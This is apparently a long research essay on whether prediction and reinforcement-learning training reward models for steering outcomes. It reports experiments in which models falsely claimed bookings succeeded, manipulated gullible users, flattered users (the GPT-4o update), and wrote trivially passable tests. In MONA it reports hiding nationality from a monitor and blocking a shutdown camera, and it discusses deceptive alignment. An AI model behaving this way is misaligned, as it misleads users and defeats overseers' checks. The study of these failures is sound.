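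With squared error as the loss, retraining produces the same sequence of forecasts. The convergence condition holds because γ and β are both 2 and ε is 0.6. The performative risk is then 0.2 + 0.2p − 0.2p², which is lowest when p is 0 or 1. A learner credited for its influence would announce that a concert was certain to sell out, or certain not to, and be wrong 20% of the time. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models must lie close together when a forecast's influence is weak enough and the loss meets certain conditions. In this example the influence is strong, and the stable and optimal forecasts are as far apart as they can be.

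Predictions can therefore change the data without the learner being rewarded for steering. Both learners in the example face the same concerts and loss function, but only one gets credit for changing the outcome. Developers may also add that credit on purpose. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that a stable model can perform far worse than an optimal one, and develops algorithms that reduce performative risk directly. These algorithms make sense for a lender that wants fewer losses, but they would reward steering in a system that people rely on for honest forecasts.

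### What a better scoring rule can fix

A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster its best expected score for reporting its true beliefs, as long as the report cannot affect the outcome. The logarithmic loss with its sign reversed is one such rule. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) showed that when the report can affect the outcome, any strictly proper rule can fail to reward accuracy. In some situations exactly one forecast is a fixed point, meaning that it is accurate after its own influence on the outcome is taken into account, but a different forecast scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts influence outcomes, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero. In their simulations with a rule based on squared error, the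 best-scoring forecasts were often wrong by more than 5 to 10%.

They also prove that the error is at most the strength of the forecast's influence, multiplied by the slope of G and divided by the curvature of G, where G(p) is the expected score of an accurate forecast p. The forecaster gains more from moving the outcome when G is steep, and loses more from inaccuracy when G is strongly curved. In the concert example, the limit is 0.6 × 1.62 × 0.138 = 0.134, where 0.138 is one divided by the curvature. This limit equals the gap between the forecast of 0.835 and the true frequency.

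For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues use this limit to design scoring rules under which the best-scoring forecast is as close to accurate as desired, provided its influence is bounded. They prove that this approach cannot make the limit arbitrarily small when there are more than two outcomes. A language model chooses among thousands of possible tokens, so the design would not apply to it.

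*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes a different remedy: having several predictors compete in a zero-sum contest. This could plausibly help because a predictor that makes the world more predictable also helps its rivals, so it gains no advantage when its score depends on beating them.

These difficulties concern a forecaster that accounts for its own influence when choosing the forecast that will score highest. Oesterheld and colleagues also found that repeated retraining and repeated gradient descent lead to fixed points or close to them. A fixed point can be accurate and still be bad. In their example of a newspaper that predicts bank runs, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be accurate once published. Applying their formula repeatedly shows that retraining from any forecast below 60% leads to 10%, and from any forecast above 60% leads to 90%. A learner that isn't rewarded for influencing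 the world could therefore end up causing bank runs just because its first forecast was above 60%.

### How selection can restore the reward

A developer can reintroduce credit for influence without changing the loss. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied how this happens in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They call a change in the data "auto-induced distributional shift" if the algorithm's own behaviour causes it. An incentive for such a shift is "hidden" if the shift would improve the algorithm's performance but the algorithm behaves as though it would not. Another part of the training process can then "reveal" the incentive, meaning that training begins to favour behaviour that causes the shift.

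In one simple test, a learner predicts two random numbers at every step. Both numbers average zero and the loss is squared error, so the most accurate prediction is zero for both. However, predicting more than 0.5 for one of them removes the randomness from the other at the next step. This raises the expected squared error now by at least 0.25, but lowers it at the next step by the other number's whole variance. A learner trained with ordinary gradient descent passed the test by keeping its predictions close to zero, because each update used only the error on the current numbers.

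The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best-performing 20% and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. A learner that happens to predict above 0.5 soon has an easier task than the others, so it scores well and the program copies it. With large populations, this combination often failed the test. Copying the best performers rewarded influence, even though gradient descent inside each learner still did not.

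The second test was the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, which a learner plays against its past and future selves. Cooperating lowers the learner's reward by half a point now and raises it by a full point at the next step. Learners trained only on their present reward almost always defected, but many cooperated once the researchers added population-based training.

This happened even when the program selected learners after every single step, too soon for the later reward to count. Krueger and colleagues suggest that this was because cooperation is correlated across steps, so a learner that cooperates now is probably also receiving the reward for cooperating at the previous step. Q-learning, which estimates the reward of each action from experience, could also mistakenly credit the current action with that reward, without any selection among learners. In three of five runs it kept cooperating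 80 to 90% of the time, although the researchers had set it to ignore future rewards. An objective that covers only the present step therefore does not guarantee that a learner will behave as if only that step mattered.

They also simulated a news service that recommends articles, in which reading about a topic increases a user's interest in it and dissatisfied users leave. Population-based training improved the recommender's accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests more. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that a learner has to be fairly competent before selection can favor changing users' interests. Because the researchers designed the simulation so that recommendations would change users, it cannot show how often this happens in real services.

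As a remedy, they proposed context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that if a learner makes its environment easier to predict, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit. In the two simple tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level of ordinary training, although with ten learners and selection after every step, cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time. Context swapping did not work well in the news simulation, and they don't settle why. This failure makes it hard to recommend for real products.

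### Choosing models by live results

Companies often try several versions of a product and keep the one that performs best. Suppose a ticket agency tests four concert forecasters in four similar cities, one in each. The first always announces 0.5, the second 0.6, the third 0.7 and the fourth 0.835. In every city, f(p) describes how the public responds to an announcement of p.

| Forecast | Loss in its own city | Loss if every city sees only the forecast of 0.5 |
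|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.600 | 0.689 | 0.714 |
| 0.700 | 0.679 | 0.780 |
| 0.835 | 0.665 | 0.991 |

If the agency compares losses from the four cities, it will keep the forecaster that announces 0.835. This happens even if none of the forecasters was trained on its own influence. If the agency instead publishes only the forecast of 0.5 and privately scores all four forecasters on the same concerts, it will keep the accurate one.

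The same reasoning applies to checkpoints, the versions of a model that developers save during training. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss on a fixed set of existing text does not reward steering, since no checkpoint has changed that text. Choosing by results from live use can reward steering if each checkpoint has influenced the people or events that determine its own results. A single choice among a few similar checkpoints would probably have little effect, because it could favour steering only if one of them already steered by chance. Repeated selection from many varied versions gives steering more opportunities to spread, as it did in the experiments with large populations. Krueger and colleagues did not test language models, so the size of this effect in practice is unknown.

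### Training on text that models wrote

Web pages are a major source of pretraining text, and language models now help write many of them. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million pages that Common Crawl, a public web archive, collected between January 2019 and August 2026. They estimate that about 24% of pages in the latest collection contained text that AI had generated or edited. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

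AI-writing detectors make mistakes, so the researchers used two and corrected for their errors with labelled texts and with pages from before 2022. Their estimate depends on those corrections, but it is more reliable than counting the pages that one detector flags. The AI share was 11.6% on the sites that other sites link to most prominently, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and 27.5% on the least prominently linked sites, which include many small businesses and personal pages. The researchers also mention a study by the company Graphite, which found that the AI share of newly published English articles levelled off between early 2025 and early 2026. The two findings are compatible, because the AI share of all pages can keep rising while new pages replace or outnumber older ones.

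These figures count pages, so they do not measure the share of words that AI wrote or show which model wrote the text. Developers also filter web text before training on it. Still, a new model is now likely to learn partly from text that earlier models wrote, perhaps including earlier versions of itself.

Model outputs that end up in later training data create feedback, but training doesn't necessarily reward a model for steering that data. A page's text is fixed once it is in the training data, so the model being trained can't improve its score by changing the text. If an earlier model wrote the page, the new model predicts it best by learning what the earlier model tended to write.

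A model's writing habits can drift in this process. Suppose people use a certain phrase in 10% of product reviews, and a quarter of the reviews in each new training set come from the previous version of the model. Because of later tuning, each version uses the phrase twice as often as it learned to expect in pretraining. If every version learns the frequencies in its data exactly, the expected frequency rises from 10% to 12.5%, then to 13.75%, and eventually approaches 15%, while the share of the model's own reviews that contain the phrase approaches 30%. If later tuning halved the use of the phrase instead, the expected frequency would fall to about 8.6%. The direction of the drift depends on the tuning, not on which direction would make reviews easier to predict.

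If models wrote all the reviews and tuning caused no distortion, the phrase's frequency would stay where it started. A model that expected the phrase in 10% of reviews would write it in 10%, and the next version would learn to expect 10%. The same would be true of 40% or any other frequency, so accuracy alone would not determine what the model should predict. In the earlier example, the human-written reviews pull the frequency back towards 10%.

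janus found it concerning that nobody knows what a model should output when it is predicting itself. A reader objected that an earlier model and its successor are separate systems, so no model is really predicting itself. This is right about any single training run, because the earlier model has finished writing. But if the two are similar, the successor may predict the earlier model's text by relying on its own tendencies, which would help those tendencies persist. The question becomes harder when a model is predicting text that it has not yet written, because its prediction then helps to determine the answer. One proposal, Scientist AI, has the model treat its own published outputs as interventions from outside instead of as evidence about the world.

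Selection could reward steering here too. Suppose a developer trained several lines of models, each on web pages that its own earlier versions had influenced, and kept the line with the lowest loss. Lines that had made their pages more predictable would have an advantage. On the real web, models from many companies learn from the same pages, so a model that made those pages more predictable would also help its competitors. The risk would be greater for a system that was often retrained on its own conversations and competed with versions that had separate users.

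### Scoring the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed the counterfactual oracle, the coin-toss design described earlier, in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017). Only hidden answers earn a score, so the oracle chooses each answer as if nobody would read it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) calls hiding an answer an erasure event.

If the operators hide one answer in a hundred, they need a hundred questions to get one scored example, and they must do without the answer to that question. Hiding answers more often would speed up learning but make the system less useful. *Counterfactual Planning* describes a variation in which erasure events happen only in the model that the system uses for planning, so real users always see the answer. The quality of the answer then depends on how well that model represents a world in which nobody saw it.

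Another drawback is that the forecast may be wrong once people read it. Suppose 40% of concerts sell out when nobody publishes a forecast. A counterfactual oracle announces 40%, and 44% then sell out. Heitzig (2026) objects to the method in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* because someone who has read an answer is no longer in the world it describes.

How much this matters depends on the question. *Counterfactual Planning* points out that people who ask about future risks want the answers to prove false, since they hope to prevent the harm. An accurate description of what would happen without a warning is useful to them. Maxwell suggests asking first what would happen if everyone ignored the forecast, and then what would happen if people took a particular action. He adds that the first question should assume people ignore other powerful predictors too, because an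 oracle could otherwise end up predicting the effects of those predictors' forecasts.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also proposed a low-bandwidth oracle, which can transmit only a limited amount of information. This restricts what a manipulative answer could contain, but it restricts useful answers in the same way.

### Answering with a set

Heitzig takes the opposite approach and accepts that forecasts will influence people, because people ask for them in order to act on them. He is concerned with how to choose among several forecasts that would all come true. In his example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will also read the answer. Announcing 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would make that number correct. An oracle that picked one of them would be deciding the company's prospects using criteria that the question did not supply.

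Heitzig's oracle therefore reports a set of probabilities. Let f(C) be the probability of success after the oracle announces the set C. Readers may also settle on some narrower part of C and act on that, so Heitzig requires the set to satisfy

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

This means the set contains every probability that could result from adopting any part of it, and no others. He proves that at least one such set always exists and that one of them is contained in all the rest. The oracle reports this smallest set. A search can build it by starting from the probability that would result if the oracle gave no answer, then repeatedly adding the reactions to the sets found so far. In some cases the search never finishes and only approaches the smallest set.

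If the oracle may report only intervals, the result is often simple. In the concert example, the frequency without a forecast is 0.4, and repeated forecasting from there leads to 0.5. The oracle would report the interval from 0.4 to 0.5, provided that the reaction to an interval always falls within the range of reactions to the single numbers in it.

In the startup example, Heitzig sets the chance of success without an answer at 0.4. The smallest set runs from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus isolated points up to 0.40. It leaves out 0.8 and 0.9, although both would be correct if announced, because the process that builds the set never reaches them. A second rule, which requires the set to include every number that would be correct if announced, gives the whole range from 0.10 to 0.90. This treats the possibilities evenly, but the founder learns very little from it. The designers still have to choose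 between the two rules, although they can do so before anyone asks a question.

In Heitzig's design, one network predicts the reaction to each possible answer and a separate search finds the set. Training can then score the network on accuracy alone, as long as no gradient passes back through the search's choice. But the network must estimate how people would react to many answers the oracle never gives, and outcomes can test only its estimate for the answer people received. Heitzig leaves open how to train the network on the other answers.

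## What changes when models are trained on outcomes

Most people use language models that were trained further after pretraining. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the last stage of ChatGPT's training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The argument about pretraining does not cover this stage, because the reward signals rate text that the model itself wrote.

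### How a token gets credit for what follows it

Let x be a prompt, y a response that the model π generates one token at a time, and R(y) the reward for the whole response. Training tries to raise the average reward, J = E[R(y)], and its gradient is

∇J = E[ Σₜ R(y) ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ].

This is the policy gradient. It follows from writing J as the sum of π(y)R(y) over all possible responses y. The slope of π(y) equals π(y) times the slope of log π(y), and log π(y) is the sum of the log probabilities of the tokens. A high reward therefore makes every token in the response more likely.

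If rewards r₁, r₂ and so on arrive during the response, R(y) is their sum. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, show why a token gets no credit for rewards that came before it. Once the preceding text is fixed, the slope of the log probability averages zero over the possible next tokens, since their probabilities must add up to 1. Multiplying it by an earlier reward still gives an average of zero. What remains is

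∇J = E[ Σₜ (rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T) ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ].

Suppose an assistant begins 30% of its answers to arithmetic questions with "First" and works through the steps, and begins the other 70% with "The" and answers at once. It is right 80% of the time after "First" and 50% of the time after "The". If a right answer earns a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.59, and the slope of J with respect to the score of "First" is 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.59) = 0.063. Training on this reward raises the score because what follows "First" is more likely to be right. Training on the prediction loss would not change the score if people also began 30% of such answers with "First".

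The same thing can happen with the ordinary prediction loss. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes STaR, a method in which a model generates answers, a program discards the wrong ones, and the model trains on the rest by next-token prediction. In the arithmetic example, "First" would begin 24 of every 59 surviving answers (41%) after one round and 52% after a second. The loss formula is the same as in pretraining, but the training text now consists of model outputs that reached correct answers.

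### Three places where an effect can fall

Reinforcement learning adds up rewards over an episode, which may be one response, a conversation or a long task. It rewards steering towards an effect only if that effect can change the reward within the episode.

| Where the effect falls | Example | Does the reward credit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Later in the model's own text | Working through the steps makes the final answer more accurate | Yes, if the later text affects the reward |
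| On a grader or user | Flattery raises the user's rating | Yes, if the rating counts towards the reward |
| After the episode | Advice changes what the user does next year | Not directly |

Developers often want the first kind of steering, since it teaches a model to reason before answering. The second kind can be useful too, because a clear explanation's rating also depends on its effect on a reader.

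The entry in the last row is "not directly" because the selection effects described earlier could still apply, for example if a developer keeps whichever version of a model has the most returning users after a year.

### Reasoning before a scored prediction

Some recent methods apply reinforcement learning to the text used for pretraining. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives a model the beginning of an existing passage and has it write out its reasoning before it predicts what comes next. The reward is 1 if the prediction exactly matches the start of the true continuation and ends at a token boundary, and 0 otherwise. The model makes eight attempts at each position, and training favours the more successful ones.

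The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 4,428 competition mathematics problems and their solutions, skipping tokens that were easy to predict. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions on 200 other problems from the same collection.

| Model and method | Easy tokens | Medium tokens | Hard tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, predicting directly | 41.60 | 29.46 | 20.43 |
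| Original model, reasoning first | 3.31 | 1.66 | 1.41 |
| After the new training, reasoning first | 45.11 | 33.56 | 23.75 |

The fairest comparison is between the first and last rows, because the original model had not practised reasoning about the next token. The gain between those rows is three to four points. However, the original model had already learned to reason about problems, so the experiment does not show what this method would do from the start of pretraining.

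In one example, the passage begins "Electric force grows with charge" and the next word is "size". Training rewards a remark in the model's reasoning for making the answer "size" more likely. The model is therefore rewarded for steering its own reasoning, but not for steering the passage, because the next word is "size" whatever the model writes. The remark also gets no credit for predictions at other positions, where the model is given the true text without its earlier reasoning.

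The all-or-nothing reward pushes a model towards its single best guess. If A follows 60% of the time and B 40%, a model that always answers A is right 60% of the time, while one that answers A and B at their true frequencies is right 52% of the time. *RLP* (2025) keeps the logarithmic score. It rewards a piece of reasoning by how much it raises the log probability of the true next token, compared with a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts without reasoning. Raising that probability from 0.25 to 0.5 gives a reward of ln 2, or about 0.69. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) has the model reason about the next segment of a text instead of the next token. Both methods again take the answer from existing text, so they reward a model for steering its reasoning but not for steering the passage.

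### Learning from a teacher's scores

In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher model. If the student only predicts text that the teacher has already written, the training is consequence-blind. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text itself, and the teacher scores each token given the student's own earlier words. The score is

rₜ = log q(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

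where q is the teacher's probability and π the student's. It is positive when the teacher considers the token more likely than the student did. Zhang (2026), in *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation*, lists reports on the Qwen3, MiMo, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 models among those that describe methods of this kind.

Whether the method rewards steering depends on which scores each token receives credit for. Fu and colleagues write the general case as

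rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …,

with γ between 0 and 1. When γ is 1, a token gets credit for how well the student imitates the teacher from there to the end. When γ is 0, it gets credit only for its own score.

Suppose the teacher begins a text with A 60% of the time and with B otherwise. After B, the student can imitate the teacher perfectly, but after A it is too small to do so, and the best it can manage leaves a divergence of 1 bit. If q is now the student's probability of starting with A, the total divergence in bits is

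q log₂(q/0.6) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/0.4) + q.

With γ at 1, training minimises the whole expression, and the best q is 3/7, or about 0.43. The best q is below 0.6 because the student imitates the teacher badly after A. With γ at 0, the last term does not affect how the first letter is trained, so the best q is 0.6. The full version does not favour predictable text as such, because if the student could imitate the teacher perfectly after A, the best q would be 0.6 however many continuations A had.

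With several teachers, training can reward even a student of unlimited capacity for steering. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) derives the best imitation of a group of teachers when the later scores count. For each token, the target is proportional to a weighted geometric mean of the teachers' probabilities, multiplied by a value for everything that could follow. With one teacher, that value is always 1. Suppose two equally weighted teachers both start with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, and agree on what follows B. After A, one gives two possible words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other reverses them. The geometric means are 0.3 and 0.3, so the value after A is 0.6, compared with 1 after B. The target for A is therefore 0.36/(0.36 + 0.40), or 47%. Training rewards the student for choosing A less often than either teacher does, because the teachers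 disagree on what follows it.

An early method, *MiniLLM* (2023), treated the teacher's judgement as a reward for reinforcement learning. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that MiniLLM's gradient connects each token to everything that comes after it. Most current methods update each token without the teacher's scores for later tokens. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* sets the discount factor γ to zero, so the student optimises each token "with no consideration for future tokens". The company considers higher values more mathematically correct but found no practical benefit from them. *CADENCE* (2026) describes the same simplification as standard practice.

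Developers drop these terms to make training more stable. Fu and colleagues show that the worst-case bound on the gradient's random variation grows with the square of the text's length when γ is 0, and with its fourth power when γ is 1. Doubling the length therefore multiplies the bound by 4 in the first case and by 16 in the second. A more stable algorithm could give developers a reason to restore the later terms, which would also restore the reward for steering.

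Dropping the terms also leaves some bad behaviors uncorrected. In one case from Fu and colleagues, the student fell into a repetitive loop, and the teacher kept giving the repeated words high probabilities because repetition was by then the likely continuation. With γ at 0, training does not penalize the words that started the loop for the repetition that followed.

A student model can still learn to influence outcomes by imitating its teacher. Thinking Machines describes a student that treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as simple arithmetic. The teacher's scores penalised the words that began the mistaken approach, not the wrong answer at the end, because the teacher's probabilities for each word reflected where that word was likely to lead. If outcome-based training had taught a teacher to flatter users, a student could copy the flattery without receiving any user ratings.

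### Rewarding users' approval

When a model's reward comes from people, training can favour influencing them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), using 128,000 opening prompts in four settings: therapy-style conversations, booking a trip or a table, advice about risky behaviour, and political questions. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. In each round, the researchers added up the ratings in each conversation and used the conversations with the highest and lowest totals as good and bad examples for further training. A reply could therefore gain credit from a later rating in the same conversation.

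The experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. Its safety training made it behave well in nearly all the settings, but within a few rounds of training it learned harmful behaviour in all four. In the booking setting, the booking tool always failed, and users tended to give a poor rating if the assistant admitted this. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip.

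The model comes closest to influencing the world in the advice setting. Simulated users who were unsure about an activity such as gambling enjoyed it if they tried it, and then rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made users more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues call this setting unrealistic, but it is a case where reinforcement learning rewarded a reply for what a user did next.

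In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only some users willing to reward harmful encouragement. Even when these were 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from details such as signs of gullibility, and encouraged their harmful habits while treating everyone else appropriately. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity.

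Two remedies did not work reliably. Mixing in ordinary safety data did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations often helped. In the booking setting, however, the trained model replaced lies about successful bookings with subtler attempts to discourage the user, because training still rewarded other ways of getting a good rating.

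The same pattern appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. But the researchers chose settings where they expected problems, and no real people took part, so the results do not show how often this would happen in a commercial product. Conversations had only one or two scored turns, and trials with up to ten turns showed no clear increase in harm, apparently because training became unstable. Williams and colleagues also cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human ratings led models to mislead the people rating their answers to factual and coding questions.

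### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A milder version of the problem soon appeared in a real product. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

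The GPT-4o update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In its first statement, quoted in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A thumbs-up records whether someone liked a reply and cannot include what happens after they act on it.

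User approval shaped the model in training and then helped select it for release, much as the ticket agency in the earlier example would select a forecaster by its live results. OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' reactions.

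This fits what the policy gradient would lead us to expect, but OpenAI changed several things at once, including how it used fresh data and memory of past conversations. It did not publish a comparison that isolated the effect of the thumbs signal. The model also did not need to plan to flatter people, because a reward for single replies is enough to explain the behaviour.

### Limiting credit to one step

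Developers could instead keep reinforcement learning but limit how far back rewards are credited to earlier actions. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to maximise the immediate reward plus all later rewards. MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be in future, made without observing the results.

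Farquhar and colleagues use the theory of control incentives described earlier to compare MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning. When an agent trained with MONA chooses an action, it has an incentive to influence its present reward and the overseer's present approval, but not later states or rewards. An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning has an incentive to influence all of them.

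The researchers compared the two methods in three settings, using the same rewards for both. In the first, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Another model rated whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole task. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that were trivially easy to pass. It earned high rewards, but its code did badly on thorough tests that the researchers had held back. With MONA, the model earned lower rewards but wrote better code. The researchers repeated each method ten times. To leave room for improvement, they had told the model to act as a bad programmer at the start, and they think this affected what it learned.

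In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten version alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to encode the nationality in the tone of its rewrite, such as by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, this model's accuracy fell sharply. The swap made no difference to the model trained with MONA, which scored about as well as it could without using nationality.

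A mistake in one experiment suggests that the model did not learn to hide its hints about nationality to evade the monitor, a second model that penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers had accidentally reversed the penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the model still used hidden hints. The reward for good loan decisions explains why the model passed on the information, but not why it did so secretly. The researchers suspect that earlier training had made it reluctant to mention nationality.

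In the third setting, a simple program moved boxes on a grid and earned a point for each one it pushed into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the task after the first box. Programs that optimised over many steps blocked the camera and pushed in a second box, but a fully myopic one did not.

The result depended on where the approval came from. When Farquhar and colleagues scored each summary in the loan setting by giving it to a fixed copy of the model and checking the resulting decision, the hidden hints came back. Training still covered only one step, but the score for that step now depended on what the summary caused.

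A step in these experiments is also much longer than a token. It lasts until the model receives a reward or a response from its environment, so it can be an entire program or summary. Within the step, training still credits early words for their effect on later ones and on the grader. MONA therefore does not prevent a model from flattering its overseer, or from writing code that just returns the expected test results. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making steps short enough for people to evaluate accurately. They do not recommend MONA for current systems, because it also stops a model from learning good strategies that its overseers cannot foresee.

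### What we can infer about a model with mixed training

A reward for steering still has an effect when the model is also trained on existing text. *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (2025) uses a single objective that combines reinforcement learning on a few difficult tokens with teacher forcing on the rest. The balance depends on the weight of each part. In the arithmetic example, suppose people begin 30% of their answers with "First", and training minimises the prediction loss on that word minus β times the average reward. The optimal probability of "First" is then about 37% when β is 1 and 79% when β is 10.

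Outsiders rarely know these weights for commercial models. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like a response among the things it considers when designing rewards, but does not give their relative importance. We can infer that including users' ratings creates some incentive to influence users, but not that the model learned to do so. Other rewards may outweigh the incentive, and training cannot reinforce a strategy that the model never tries.

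The order and amount of each kind of training are also poor guides to whether a model steers. Pretraining covers far more text than the experiments by Williams and colleagues did, yet a few rounds of feedback changed their model's behaviour. A model whose final training stage was next-token prediction could still steer if the text came from a teacher model that had learned to steer.

A single flattering reply is not enough to tell whether reinforcement learning caused the flattery, because the model could have learned it from pretraining text, in which people flatter each other. Developers can test this by giving the same prompts to versions saved before and after reinforcement learning. They can also change one fact that should not matter, as Farquhar and colleagues did with nationality, and see whether the outcome changes. Such tests can show that outcome-based training changed how a model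 influences its grader or user, but not whether the model has acquired aims that extend beyond the episode. The reward did not directly credit such aims, but it may not have ruled them out.

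## Why the missing reward does not settle what the model pursues

The prediction loss depends only on the probabilities a model assigns to the training text. Two models that assign the same probabilities to all of that text have the same loss, even if one has a goal and the other does not. A model could therefore acquire a goal that training never rewarded, as long as it still predicted the text well.

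Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues introduced the usual vocabulary for this problem in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches for parameters that give a low loss. The network it produces might be one too, for example if it compares plans before choosing an output. Gradient descent's objective is called the base objective, which in pretraining is the prediction loss. The trained network's objective, if it has one, is called its mesa-objective.

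In one example, an agent learns to find its way through mazes and earns a reward for reaching a door. Every door in training is red, so an agent that aims for doors earns the same reward as one that aims for red things. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, the first agent would go to a door and the second to a red object.

A trained model need not have a mesa-objective. Hubinger and colleagues compare such a system to a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so. A language model might likewise predict well by applying many learned rules, none of which serves an overall aim.

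### Three candidates

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) lists nine things a capable language model might be internally. Three of them show most clearly what the loss does not determine. In the earlier example, 60% of texts begin with A, which has eight equally likely continuations, and the other 40% begin with B, which has only one.

The first candidate is a predictor with no aims about the world. It outputs its estimate of each next token's probability, so it gives A a probability of 0.6 both in training and in deployment (when people use the finished model).

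The second model pursues accuracy in its future predictions. If it does not account for the training text being fixed, it will shift probability towards B during training to make the next token easier to predict. If it does account for this, the shift has no benefit, and it will give A the accurate probability of 0.6. In deployment, the letters it writes become part of the text. If it also counts those letters as the right answers, it can get a perfect score by always writing B.

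The third candidate has a goal unrelated to prediction, such as maximizing the number of paperclips. It predicts well in training only because gradient descent would otherwise change it, and it expects to be able to pursue its goal later. This would be deceptive alignment. The 2023 paper argues that this is the main way a model with an unrelated goal could predict text well, because a model that pursued such a goal openly would lose accuracy.

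| Candidate | Probability of A in training | Behaviour in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor with no aims about the world | 0.6 | Gives A a probability of 0.6 |
| Cares about future accuracy, unaware that the training text is fixed | Below 0.6 | Favours B |
| Cares about future accuracy, aware that the training text is fixed | 0.6 | Favours B when its output affects later text |
| Predicts well for some other end | 0.6 | Predicts accurately until another output would serve its end |

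Three of the four rows have the same entry for training, so the training loss cannot tell them apart.

Hubinger and colleagues set aside the possibility that a very capable model is a loose collection of heuristics, because predicting people should require some optimisation. That reason seems insufficient. A model may need to search through chess moves to predict a player, but that search can be one part of a network that has no overall aim.

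They also describe how the first candidate could come to resemble the second. A good predictor has to manage its own computing effort by modelling the relevant parts of the world closely and ignoring the rest. If it treated the outside world as another resource for making predictions, it might start to change the world to make predicting easier. They think it would be very hard to tell from a model's behaviour whether it distinguishes correctly between itself and the world.

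### The case that pretraining disfavours other aims

Steering during training increases a model's loss. In the A and B example, giving A a probability of 0.23 adds about 0.45 bits per text. Steering only slightly, by giving A a probability of 0.59, adds about 0.0003 bits, and if the continuation followed the model's own letter, the same change would reduce the loss on the next token by 0.03 bits. Training should therefore remove strong steering quickly and slight steering slowly, but it pushes the probability towards 0.6 in both cases.

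An aim that has no effect on predictions could still use some of a network's capacity. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) describes the extra reasoning that a model with a hidden long-term goal would need. The model would have to work out that doing well in training serves the goal, and keep checking whether it was time to act. Preparing for later tokens also competes with the present prediction for capacity, but it lowers the loss, whereas reasoning about a hidden goal would use capacity without improving any prediction.

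*Conditioning Predictive Models* adds that pretraining gives a model little reason to work out its own place in the world, which the third candidate would have to do. The prediction loss also doesn't directly reward caring about long-term outcomes, so gradient descent would need a further step to produce a model that cares about them.

These considerations make a good case against a model that steers throughout training. They are weaker against one that steers only afterwards.

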